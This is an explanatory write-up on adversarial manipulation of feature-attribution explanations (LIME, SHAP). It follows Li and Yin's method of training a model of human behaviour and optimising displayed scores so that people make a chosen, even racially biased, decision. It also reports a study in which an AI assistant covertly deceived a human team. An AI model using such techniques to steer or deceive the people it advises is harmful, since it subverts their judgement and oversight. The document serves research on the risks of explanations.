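# Manipulating Feature-Attribution Explanations to Steer Human Decisions

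## Feature attributions in AI-assisted decisions and where they can be altered

Many AI systems propose a decision (the AI recommendation) that a person (the decision maker) accepts or rejects. The underlying models are usually too complex to read, so developers often add a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a signed score for its contribution to one prediction. They hope the scores will help the decision maker tell good recommendations from bad ones. But anyone who can change the scores may be able to change what the decision maker does without changing the recommendation.

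Li and Yin (2024) used four tasks with paid online participants in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. In one, a participant reads a criminal defendant's profile and judges whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. The profile has eight features, including age, gender, race, the number of earlier adult offences and the degree of the current charge. An AI model recommends an answer. The model in this task is a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, and it was right in 62% of cases. The feature scores appear beside its answer and can be pictured as a bar chart. A long bar to the right for a heavy criminal record counts towards "will reoffend", and a shorter bar to the left for an age of 45 counts against it. These scores are the only information on the screen about how the model reached its answer.

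Li and Yin produced the scores with two methods, LIME and SHAP, which both give post-hoc explanations. A separate program computes these explanations after training and leaves the model itself unreadable.

### How LIME computes its scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method needs no view of the model's inner workings, only its output for any input. It fits a simple weighted linear model to those outputs near one case. For the defendant it runs like this:

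1. The program makes a large number of altered copies of the profile, typically thousands. In each copy it keeps some features and replaces the rest, and a string of eight ones and zeros, $z'$, records which ones it kept.
2. It sends every copy $z$ to the AI model and stores the predicted probability of reoffending, $f(z)$.
3. It gives each copy a weight for its closeness to the real profile, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
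4. It fits a linear model $g$ that makes the weighted squared error, $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, as small as possible, with a limit on how many features $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

Someone has to choose the settings in these steps. For tabular records, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes taking the replacement values from a probability distribution or using a fixed reference value. Another setting, the width $\sigma$, controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as more of its features are replaced. If $D$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the strings of ones and zeros, a copy with $k$ replaced features has $D^2 = k$. With $\sigma^2 = 4$, a copy with one replaced feature gets a weight of 0.78 and a copy with all eight replaced gets 0.14. With $\sigma^2 = 16$, the weights are 0.94 and 0.61, so a profile that has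 nothing in common with the defendant still gets about two-thirds the weight of a near neighbour.

The error in the fourth step measures fidelity, or how closely an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues require fidelity only near the case, since a linear fit may work well around one defendant and badly around another. If the model's output bends sharply near the case, no linear fit will be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the error and showing it to the user. Because the copies are random, LIME can also return different scores for the same defendant on a second run, which is one of the instabilities Knab and colleagues list.

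### How SHAP computes its scores

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the gain. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the prediction to expect when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

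$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is how much the expected prediction changes when one learns feature $i$ after knowing $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average of this change over every order in which one could learn the features.

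Two features are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model predicts a 0.40 probability of reoffending for the average defendant. Knowing only this defendant's criminal record raises the figure to 0.70, knowing only the age lowers it to 0.30, and knowing both gives 0.56. If the record comes first, it adds 0.30 and the age then takes away 0.14. If the age comes first, it takes away 0.10 and the record then adds 0.26. Averaging the two orders gives

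- record: (0.30 + 0.26) / 2 = +0.28
- age: (−0.14 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.12

The two scores sum to 0.16, which is the prediction of 0.56 minus the average prediction of 0.40. Exact SHAP values always sum to this difference, a property called additivity, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms. Their other two conditions are that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero, and that a feature's score must not fall if a changed model relies on that feature at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions.

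LIME's scores need not add up in this way, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression computes Shapley values if it uses different weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, puts infinite weight on the copy with every feature and the copy with none, which forces the scores to add up. It can consider all 256 subsets of eight features, but with many more features it has to sample the subsets.

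Additive scores measure how far a prediction is from the average case, not from the decision threshold. A defendant with a predicted probability of 0.45 would have scores that sum to +0.05, even though the model would recommend "will not reoffend" if the cut-off were one half. A correct total also does not show that it has been divided correctly among the features. If the two scores in the example were swapped, so that the record got −0.12 and the age +0.28, the sum would still be 0.16, but the chart would show a heavy record counting in the defendant's favour.

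### From the case to the final decision

Li and Yin write the whole situation in four symbols. The case is a list of feature values, $x$. The AI model $M$ turns it into a recommendation $y^m = M(x)$, coded 1 for "will reoffend" and −1 for "will not". The explanation method $\mathcal{E}$ produces the scores $e$, one for each feature. The decision maker sees all of this and makes the final decision $y^h$:

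$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;M\;}\; y^m \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{E}\;}\; e \;\xrightarrow{\;H\;}\; y^h, \qquad y^h = H(x, y^m, e).$$

$H$ stands for the mental process by which the person reaches a decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. A manipulated explanation $e'$ is one that somebody has chosen for its effect on $H$ instead of its accuracy about $M$. The target decision $\hat{y}^h$ is the one the manipulator wants the person to make.

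*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes almost the same chain for large language models, which write their explanations as prose. In both versions, the decision maker can check the case against what they know of the world and compare the recommendation with their own judgement. The scores are harder to check because they describe a calculation inside a model that the decision maker has never seen.

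### Where an adversary can act

Each part of the chain before the person offers a way in.

| What changes | What the adversary leaves alone | Access needed | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on display ($e \to e'$) | Case, AI model, recommendation | Control of any stage between the explanation program and the screen | Vendor, operator, or software between model and screen |
| Explanation method or its settings | Case, AI model, recommendation | Control of the explanation program's configuration | Vendor, or an operator who configures the tool |
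| AI model ($M \to M'$) | Nearly all of the model's predictions | Control of training, of later adjustment, or of the training data | Vendor, training contractor, data supplier |
| Input ($x \to x'$) | AI model, and usually the recommendation | The ability to submit or edit the case | Applicant, data-entry staff, software that passes on the record |

Changing the displayed scores is technically the least demanding option for the adversary. Li and Yin assume the adversary has no access to the AI model. Instead, the adversary needs data on how people respond, which is used to train a behaviour model that predicts a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation shown. The adversary then replaces $e$ with scores chosen using this behaviour model. Because measuring fidelity also requires access to the AI model, Li and Yin use a weaker test, the consistency constraint,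 which requires that the scores still add up to support for the AI recommendation. The exchanged bars in the example above would pass because they have the same positive total as the honest pair.

Fan and colleagues describe who might hold such a position in practice. In one scenario, a financial assistant shows its explanations on a web page, and software between the model and the page can intercept and rewrite them but has no access to the model's own outputs. Fan and colleagues have written explanations in mind, but a script that redraws a bar chart would need no more access than this.

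Changing the explanation method or its settings can alter the scores without anyone falsifying them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ran four explanation methods on one model's prediction for one person in a standard income dataset. A version of SHAP gave a large score to the first of the twelve features, while DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would reverse the prediction, gave its largest score to the ninth. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

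Even when the method is fixed, the operator chooses what to compare the case with. In the two-feature example, suppose the operator computes SHAP scores against a reference group of people who all share the defendant's criminal record, and whose ages are spread like everyone else's. The average prediction in that group is 0.70. Because everyone in the group has the same record, its score drops from +0.28 to zero, and the score for age is the whole difference between the average and the defendant's prediction, −0.14. The prediction is still 0.56, and the new scores are correct SHAP values for the new reference group. Readers can interpret them only if they know which group the operator used. For this reason, and because every attribution method involves such choices, Sarpong and Commey want studies to report them.

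Someone who can change the AI model can also alter its feature attributions. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys attacks that retrain or replace a model so that its explanations change while its predictions stay almost the same. The vendor is the obvious party to make such a change, but someone who only supplies training data may be able to cause a similar one.

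At the input, the adversary makes a small change to the case that shifts the attribution scores without changing the recommendation. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's predictions and explanations, not its internal weights. However, it works on photographs, where people can miss a change spread over many pixels. A profile with eight readable entries has far fewer places to hide a change, and the decision maker may notice that the age is wrong. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) argues that when a person sees the input, output and explanation together, an attack has to withstand scrutiny of all three, and that whether it does depends on the reader's expertise and the explanation's purpose.

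People who can alter an explanation do not always have a reason to. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to an applicant who may contest it. In adversarial settings, the party that explains the decision usually also built the system and gains nothing by pointing out its weaknesses. The courtroom example could be either, because the vendor and the judge both want accurate forecasts, but the vendor may also want to keep its contract.

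### What the adversary wants, and what would show success

An adversary may want a particular decision, for instance that a judge deems a defendant likely to reoffend. The adversary succeeds if the altered scores change the human decision $y^h$. Showing this requires an experiment that gives people the same cases and recommendations, randomly assigns them to see the original or altered scores, and compares the two groups' decisions. Trust ratings cannot replace this comparison, because a person may like a chart and still ignore it. Li and Yin's study roughly follows this design. Their adversary sets a target for every case, "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not reoffend" for white ones, so that many small shifts would add up to racial bias.

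Winning trust in a bad model is a different aim, and the person to persuade may be a buyer or a manager who never decides individual cases. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example of how honest scores can inform the second kind of trust, a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A seller of that classifier would have had a reason to hide the scores for those words. Testing whether hiding them works would require an experiment in which people see a model that the researchers know is bad, with either honest or misleading explanations, and then choose whether to adopt it.

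Fan and colleagues found that more than 200 participants reported similar levels of trust in correct answers and in wrong answers that came with persuasive written explanations. This is direct evidence about reported trust in single outputs explained in prose, but weaker evidence about bar charts or decisions to buy.

The third aim is to hide a model's bias from a reviewer, such as an auditor, a regulator or a lawyer acting for a rejected applicant. A researcher can demonstrate this technically by showing that the model's decisions disadvantage a group while the explanation gives the protected feature a negligible score. If the reviewer follows a mechanical rule, such as rejecting any model with race among its three highest-scoring features, this is enough to show that the biased model would pass, and no human participants are needed. A reviewer who exercises judgement or can send test cases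 to the model is harder to fool, and claims about such reviewers need evidence from reviewers.

Most of the published attacks provide technical evidence. Baniecki and Biecek describe the ten most common ones in a single notation, whose conditions cover the model's predictions and explanations but not what a person decides after reading an explanation. The results therefore apply most directly to a reviewer who relies on the scores, and only indirectly to a judge who reads a bar chart alongside a defendant's file.

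## Predicting how people respond to an explanation

Nobody can inspect the decision maker's process, $H$, so the adversary must approximate it with a behaviour model. Li and Yin used a small neural network trained on decisions people made while viewing AI recommendations and feature attributions.

### What goes into the model

The network has two layers and takes four inputs, joined into one list:

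$$[\,x,\; y^m,\; e,\; x \odot e\,]$$

The first three inputs are the case, the AI recommendation and the scores. The last, $x \odot e$, is each feature's value multiplied by its score. If every entry in a defendant's profile is a single number, the network receives 8 + 1 + 8 + 8 = 25 numbers. It uses them to estimate the probability that the person will answer "will reoffend".

Li and Yin included the product because people may shift their attention towards features that the explanation highlights. For feature $i$, a unit in the network's first layer adds up $w_i x_i + u_i e_i + v_i x_i e_i$, where $w_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are learned weights. This equals $(w_i + v_i e_i)\,x_i + u_i e_i$, so the weight on the feature's value depends on $e_i$, the length of its bar. Let $x_i$ be the number of earlier offences, with $w_i = 0.2$ and $v_i = 0.5$. Each offence then counts for 0.2 when the bar has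 length zero and for 0.4 when the bar has length 0.4. A two-layer network could learn this pattern without the product, but probably not as easily from so little data.

The training program looks for the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. If $p_j$ is the probability that the network gave to the decision actually made in record $j$, the program maximises $\sum_j \log p_j$. A decision given a probability of 90% adds −0.11 to this sum, and one given 20% adds −1.61, so confident mistakes lower the sum the most. The network's output is a probability that changes gradually with the scores, and the adversary's later search for better scores depends on this gradual change.

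Each participant in the training study saw one of three kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP or an "augmented" version, in which Li and Yin randomly hid or enlarged some of the LIME or SHAP scores to see how people would react. These random changes matter because, for a fixed AI model, the case largely determines the unaltered scores. If defendants with heavy records nearly always come with a long bar for their record, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to the record or to the bar. Randomly hiding the bar for some of these defendants lets researchers separate the two effects.

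However, hiding or enlarging a score never reverses its direction, so the behaviour model's training data included charts where a long criminal record counts in a defendant's favour only if LIME or SHAP produced them. An adversary may well want to display such charts, and the model has to extrapolate to predict how people would respond.

### Four tasks and about 4,000 decisions

Li and Yin trained a separate behaviour model for each of four tasks. Two tasks use personal profiles. One is the recidivism task, and the other is an income task in which participants see seven facts about a person, such as education, occupation and weekly working hours, and judge whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other two tasks use short texts, which participants judge for bias in one task and toxicity in the other. The AI models for the profile tasks are random forests. For the text tasks,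 Li and Yin adapted BERT, a language model that converts text into numbers a classifier can use.

| Task | AI model's accuracy | Participants | Decisions (participants × 15) | Behaviour model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 1,170 | 0.74 |
| Recidivism | 62% | 80 | 1,200 | 0.79 |
| Biased text | 79% | 72 | 1,080 | 0.65 |
| Toxic text | 86% | 42 | 630 | 0.76 |

Li and Yin recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research. After a tutorial, the participants judged five practice cases without AI help and learned the correct answer after each one. They then made 15 decisions while seeing the AI recommendation and one kind of explanation.

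The accuracies in the last column come from five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the decisions into five parts and, for each part, trains a network on the other four and tests it on that part. Each network was therefore trained on about 940 decisions for income and 500 for toxic text. Training went through these ten times in batches of 128, making about 80 weight updates for income and 40 for toxic text. If the three kinds of explanation were equally common, only about 210 of the toxic-text decisions involved the randomly altered scores.

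The small scale keeps an adversary's costs low. Li and Yin paid each participant $1.20, plus a possible $1 bonus for accuracy above 85%, so the base pay for all 272 people came to about $326. One consumer graphics card was enough for all the computing. A company that already runs a decision aid might not need to pay participants, because its logs could contain the cases, recommendations, scores and decisions. Li and Yin warn that such interaction data needs protection.

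### What the accuracies show

Li and Yin consider these accuracies reasonable and go on to use the models, but they report no baseline, and a figure such as 0.76 means little without one. The obvious baseline is a rule that predicts people always follow the AI. Its accuracy would be the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation.

For toxic text, other figures in the study allow a rough estimate of how often participants agreed with the AI model. In the later experiments, participants who saw honest explanations were right more than 80% of the time, and the AI model was right 86% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, those accuracies mean they must have agreed at least 66% of the time, or about 72% if their mistakes were unrelated. Participants saw the AI model's recommendation before answering, so they probably repeated some of its mistakes and agreed with it more than 72% of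 the time. The estimate relies on different participants from those in the training study, but it suggests that the behaviour model's 0.76 may be only slightly better than always predicting that people follow the AI, and could be worse.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well simulated users could predict the decisions of professional fraud analysts. The analysts had reviewed online purchases using a fraud score from an AI model and an explanation listing the six most important features. The simulated users were trained on the purchase details, the fraud score and the explanation. Predictions were measured by the probability that a purchase the analyst called fraudulent ranks above one the analyst called legitimate, so 0.5 is chance. The simulated users reached between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the explanation method,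 and the fraud score alone did about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73. The simulated users were trained to detect fraud rather than to imitate analysts, so a model trained on the analysts' decisions might have done better. Still, the comparison shows how much of a person's behaviour the AI model's output can predict by itself.

Many decisions can also be predicted from the features of the case, without any explanation. For another part of their study, Li and Yin collected decisions from 40 people per task who had no AI help, and fitted similar networks to those decisions. These networks predicted 81% of the decisions about income, 84% about recidivism, 62% about biased text and 79% about toxic text. In every task except biased text, they were more accurate than the behaviour model, which also received the recommendation and the scores. This does not show that the scores were useless, because the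 two sets of figures come from different people and AI advice may make decisions harder to predict. Li and Yin do not report a direct test, which would fit the behaviour model to the same decisions with and without the scores and compare the results.

They also do not say how they split the decisions into five parts for cross-validation. If the split was random, about 12 of each person's 15 decisions would be in the training data and three in the test data. This overlap in participants is a lesser concern because the network receives nothing that identifies the participant, so it cannot simply look up someone's habits. It would be a bigger problem if the same case appeared in both the training and test data, because the network could then learn how most people answered that case. Testing on people and cases that are both absent from the training data would show how well the model predicts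 a new person's decision about a new defendant.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Treating all 630 toxic-text decisions as independent gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made 15 decisions, and decisions by the same person tend to be similar. To prevent misuse, Li and Yin release their data and code only to people who apply for permission, so outside researchers cannot easily settle these questions.

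### Predicting a decision and causing it

Even a very accurate behaviour model could be useless to an adversary if it wrongly predicts how people respond to a changed explanation. Suppose 100 defendants have heavy records, all shown with a long bar for their record, and people say "will reoffend" about 80 of them because of the record alone. A network that predicted people's answers from the bar alone would be right about those 80. If the adversary then removed the bar, the network might predict that people would change their answers, but they would still say "will reoffend" about the same 80 defendants.

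The random changes in the augmented explanations offer some protection against this mistake because they vary the scores independently of the case. Randomly assigning participants to a type of explanation also helps, if Li and Yin did this in the training study as they did later. But the cross-validated accuracy combines all the decisions, so it does not show how well the model predicts the effect of changing the scores. One could measure this by pairing participants who saw the same case and recommendation but different scores, and checking whether the model predicts the difference in their answers.

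Conversely, a model with modest accuracy can be useful to an adversary who wants to influence many decisions. The adversary needs to know only which way a change in the scores pushes people on average, and a model can predict this correctly while mispredicting many individual answers. The experiments in which Li and Yin showed new participants the manipulated explanations test whether their models did so.

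### Modelling the person and the AI's influence separately

Li and Yin's network mixes a person's own view of the case with the influence of the AI. Li, Lu and Yin (2024) modeled the two separately in *Decoding AI's Nudge*. They randomly assigned 202 people from another paid platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, to judge whether patients had diabetes, either alone or with one of three kinds of AI help. They used the judgments of those who worked alone to estimate how people weigh the six facts in a patient's file, then estimated how each kind of help changes those weights.

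In one group, participants saw no recommendation, only a highlight on the two features with the most influence on the AI model's prediction. The predicted probability of a "diabetes" answer in this group is

$$\delta\,H(e \odot x) + (1-\delta)\,H\bigl((1-e) \odot x\bigr),$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for a highlighted feature and 0 for any other. The first $H$ is the person's judgement from the highlighted features alone, the second is their judgement from the rest, and $\delta$ is the share of attention that goes to the highlights. Suppose the two highlighted features suggest a probability of 0.8 and the other four suggest 0.3. A person with $\delta = 0.2$ ends up at 0.40 and answers "no diabetes", while a person with $\delta = 0.5$ ends up at 0.55 and answers "diabetes". The number $\delta$ is easy to interpret, but only because the formula assumes that explanations work by redirecting attention.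 Li and colleagues estimated it from people's answers and did not measure attention directly.

Unlike Li and Yin, they compared their model with simpler ones. When participants saw the AI's recommendation and confidence straight away, their model predicted 80.0% of decisions, against 76.8% for the best alternative. When participants saw only highlights, it predicted 71.5%, slightly less than the 72.8% of logistic regression, a standard linear method. So the model's advantage disappeared in the one condition that tested explanations, although in Li and Yin's setting people also see the recommendation.

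### Simulated users and models of trust

*Decoding AI's Nudge* and Li and Yin's study both predict what people will do. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) instead train a program to find the correct answer from the same information that a participant would see. In one of their examples, the program is given a case and an explanation and has to work out what the AI model predicted. If it does well, the explanation contains useful information, and researchers have a reason to test it on people.

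Chen and colleagues found that large differences between explanations in these simulations matched large differences in human performance. They left out cognitive biases and intend the method only to help plan human studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with explanations, likewise considers it unrealistic to replace people with such simulations, because biases affect people's decisions. Leaving out biases is a serious drawback for an adversary, who wants to know which misleading bars people fail to ignore. A program rewarded for correct answers would learn to ignore such bars.

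Other models track a person's trust over time. Li, Lu and Yin (2023) built one in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* and used it to study how trust and reliance change with the stakes of a decision and with people's experience of the AI. The same research group then used this approach to design an attack in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The attacker alters images, rather than explanations, so that the AI model gives wrong recommendations. The goal is to make people stop relying on a good model, and the behaviour model helps the attacker choose when to attack.

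Lu and colleagues first had 225 people identify birds with the help of a model that was 96% accurate. An attacker spoiled five of the model's first 16 recommendations. Participants later relied on the model less when the spoiled recommendations were for birds that people could confidently identify by themselves than when the attacker had chosen the birds at random. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in reliance.

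The behaviour model built on this result is a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of several trust states that nobody can observe directly. One set of probabilities describes how a person moves between states, depending on whether they feel confident about the current case and whether the attacker has tampered with it. Another describes how likely a person in each state is to accept the recommendation. After every decision, the attacker updates an estimate of the person's state and works out whether another attack is worthwhile. Li and Yin's network doesn't take earlier decisions into account, so it models a participant's fifteenth decision in the same way as the first.

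With moderate attack costs, this strategy earned the attacker more than attacking always, never, at random or whenever people were likely to be confident. But Lu and colleagues tested it only on simulated decision makers. In one test, they simulated people with the same type of model, fitted to the bird experiment. That test shows that the strategy works if the model describes people correctly, which is still uncertain.

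In *Learning to Lie* (2025), three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team, without the people knowing that the assistant was working against them. The assistant used reinforcement learning and a model of how the team's trust develops. *Learning to Lie* tested one trust model based on earlier literature and another learned from data, and reports that both could effectively harm the team. This supports the general idea of attacking people through a model of their behaviour. However, the assistant influenced a group's discussion of answers, so the result does not show that a model can predict how people read feature scores.

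### Differences between people

For each task, Li and Yin use one network for everyone. It receives no information about the individual, so it can only learn an average response, which may fit few people well. Responses varied in the diabetes experiment by Li and colleagues, which grouped participants by their scores on three short puzzles that test whether someone stops to question an intuitive answer. Highlighted features had a larger effect on people who solved none of the puzzles than on those who solved one or two. The effect on people who solved all three was also somewhat smaller than on those who solved none, but not significantly so. Immediate recommendations, however, had the strongest influence on people who solved all three. An adversary might therefore need to use highlighted features to influence some people and recommendations to influence others.

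Li and colleagues handled such differences by estimating the AI's influence separately for each person, using half of that person's 30 decisions and testing on the other half. Their model still performed well with fewer decisions because it started from what they already knew about people in general. An adversary could likewise adapt a general behaviour model to a particular judge or loan officer after observing a few decisions. However, these results do not show how well the model would predict someone with no earlier decisions on record.

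Li and Yin's results also do not show how well a behaviour model trained on paid online participants would predict professionals or any other population, because they recruited the people in their manipulation experiments from the same platform as those who supplied the training data. In the later experiments, which followed the same procedure as the training study, participants took six to seven minutes on average, or at most about 20 seconds for each of the 20 cases. A judge has more information and more time, faces greater consequences, and may have seen the same tool fail before. Any of these differences could change how much the bars matter, and perhaps which bars matter.

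## Computing an explanation that leads to a chosen decision

After training a behaviour model, Li and Yin keep its weights fixed and vary the scores. For each case, a program searches for scores that make the target decision as likely as possible according to the model.

### The optimisation problem

For a case $x$ with recommendation $y^m$ and target decision $\hat{y}^h$, Li and Yin state the problem as

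$$\min_{e' \in \mathbb{R}^n} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}}\bigl(H_w(x, y^m, e'),\, \hat{y}^h\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}(e', y^m) \le 0.$$

$H_w$ is the behaviour model with learned weights $w$. The first loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target decision. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the person answers "will reoffend", the loss is $-\log p$ when the adversary wants that answer and $-\log(1-p)$ when the adversary wants the opposite.

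The second loss expresses the consistency constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}(e', y^m) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\sum_i e'_i\bigr) = \operatorname{sign}(y^m), \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the AI model recommends "will reoffend", the scores must add up to a positive number of any size, so a chart's total could be 0.01 or 3.

The procedure takes the target decision as an input. In their adversarial experiment, Li and Yin chose the target based on group, such as whether a defendant was Black or white in the recidivism task. In a benign version, they chose it by combining the AI recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone, because the combined answer was generally more accurate than either. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, so someone can use the same program to improve decisions or to bias them.

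### The search for the scores

Li and Yin could not solve the problem exactly, so they used gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla$ lists how quickly the loss rises as each score increases, and the program repeatedly moves the scores a little in the opposite direction:

$$e'_{t+1} = e'_t - \eta\, \nabla_{e'} \bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}}(H_w(x, y^m, e'_t), \hat{y}^h) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}(e'_t, y^m)\bigr].$$

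The constraint has become a penalty here, with a weight $\lambda$. Both experiments used the same settings.

| Setting | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | 0.01 | Multiplies the gradient to give the change in the scores |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 0.01 | Sets how much a broken constraint adds to the loss |
| Stopping threshold $\tau$ | 0.1 | Ends the search once $\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}}$ falls below it |
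| Maximum number of steps $T$ | 100 | Ends the search if it has not reached the threshold |
| Starting scores | Random, uniform between −1 and 1 | Give each run a different starting point |
| Runs per case | 5 | Their average becomes the manipulated explanation |

A loss below 0.1 means that the behaviour model gives the target decision a probability above $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%.

The program never queries the AI model or uses the original attribution. The search starts from random numbers, and neither loss measures the distance to the LIME or SHAP scores. An adversary who wanted subtle changes could start from the original scores and penalise large departures from them, but Li and Yin did not do this. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) instead alter the AI model so that LIME and SHAP conceal its biases.

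Whether to raise or lower a score can depend on the case, because the behaviour model also receives each feature's value multiplied by its score. In the notation of the previous section, raising $e_i$ by 1 changes the input to a first-layer unit by $u_i + v_i x_i$. Suppose $x_i$ is the number of earlier offences, $u_i = -0.2$ and $v_i = 0.1$. Raising the score by 1 then lowers the unit's input by 0.2 for a defendant with no earlier offences, but raises it by 0.3 for a defendant with five.

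### An example with three features

A simpler behaviour model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose an AI model recommends "yes, will reoffend" on the basis of three features: criminal record, current charge and age. The adversary wants the person to answer "no". For this case, an invented logistic behaviour model predicts the chance of a "yes" as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 0.6 + 0.8e_1 + 1.2e_2 - 0.5e_3.$$

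Longer bars for the record and the charge make people more likely to agree with the AI model, while a longer bar for age makes them less likely to, perhaps because they think age is a poor reason. The original scores (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) give $z = 1.33$ and $p = 0.79$.

Because the target is "no", the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p$, and the derivatives of $z$ with respect to the three scores are the coefficients. By the chain rule,

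$$\nabla_e \mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}} = p\,(0.8,\; 1.2,\; -0.5).$$

The program therefore shortens the first two bars and lengthens the third, changing the second score fastest. With a step size of 0.01, the first step changes the original scores by (−0.006, −0.009, +0.004) and lowers $p$ from 0.791 to 0.788.

| Scores for record, charge and age | Sum | $z$ | Predicted chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
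| (0.4, 0.3, −0.1), original | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| (−0.2, −0.3, 0.6) | 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.45 |
| (0.1, −0.4, 0.9) | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.44 |

In the second row, the record and the charge both count against reoffending, but a long bar for age keeps the total positive. Although the chart still supports "yes", the behaviour model now predicts by a narrow margin that the person will answer "no".

The third row achieves this without changing the sum. The adversary can find such a chart by first subtracting the average coefficient, 0.5, from each coefficient, which gives (0.3, 0.7, −1.0). These entries add up to zero, so subtracting this vector from the scores leaves their total unchanged. Each subtraction lowers $z$ by 1.58. In this example, the adversary can repeat it until the predicted chance of "yes" is close to zero.

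This is a general weakness of the constraint. It fixes only the sum of the scores, but people may respond strongly to a unit of score on one feature and hardly at all to a unit on another. The adversary can therefore put the required support on the features where it persuades people least. In a logistic model of people's decisions, this would be impossible only if all features had equal coefficients. With the eight features of the recidivism task, the adversary can still move the scores in seven independent directions while keeping their sum fixed.

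### Whether the penalty enforces the constraint

Li and Yin's published equations and settings lead to the following problems, which they do not discuss. The consistency loss is either 0 or 1, and it jumps between the two only where the scores add up to exactly zero. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, and scaling it by $\lambda$ does not change that, so the penalty as written does not influence the search.

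When the example runs for 100 steps from the original scores, their sum drops below zero after about 57 steps, while the predicted chance of "yes" is still 0.60. The penalty does not counteract this, and the search ends near (−0.10, −0.45, 0.21). These scores sum to −0.34, so they support "no" even though the AI model recommends "yes".

Programmers often replace a step function with one that has a usable slope. Li and Yin mention no such substitute, though their restricted code may contain one. A common choice would be $\max(0, -y^m \sum_i e'_i)$, which grows as the sum moves further to the wrong side. With Li and Yin's settings, this function would change each score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per iteration. Over the whole search, each score would change by at most 0.01, and the sum of eight scores by at most 0.08.

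The penalty's weakness matters more with random starts, because half of them have a sum with the wrong sign before the search begins. A much steeper substitute could correct this, as could discarding failed runs or representing the scores in a form that cannot violate the constraint. Li and Yin describe none of these measures. The correlation they report between the sums and the AI predictions is as low as 0.38, for the adversarial scores in the recidivism task, so some scores may violate the constraint.

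An adversary could easily fix this problem in the example by having the program add the same amount to all three scores whenever their sum turns negative, bringing the total back just above zero. After 100 steps, the predicted chance of "yes" would then be about 0.51 instead of 0.47. The search would be slightly slower, but a few more steps would bring the prediction below one half.

### What averaging and the step limit do

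If all five runs satisfy the constraint, their average does too, because the sum of the averaged scores is the average of five positive sums and is therefore positive.

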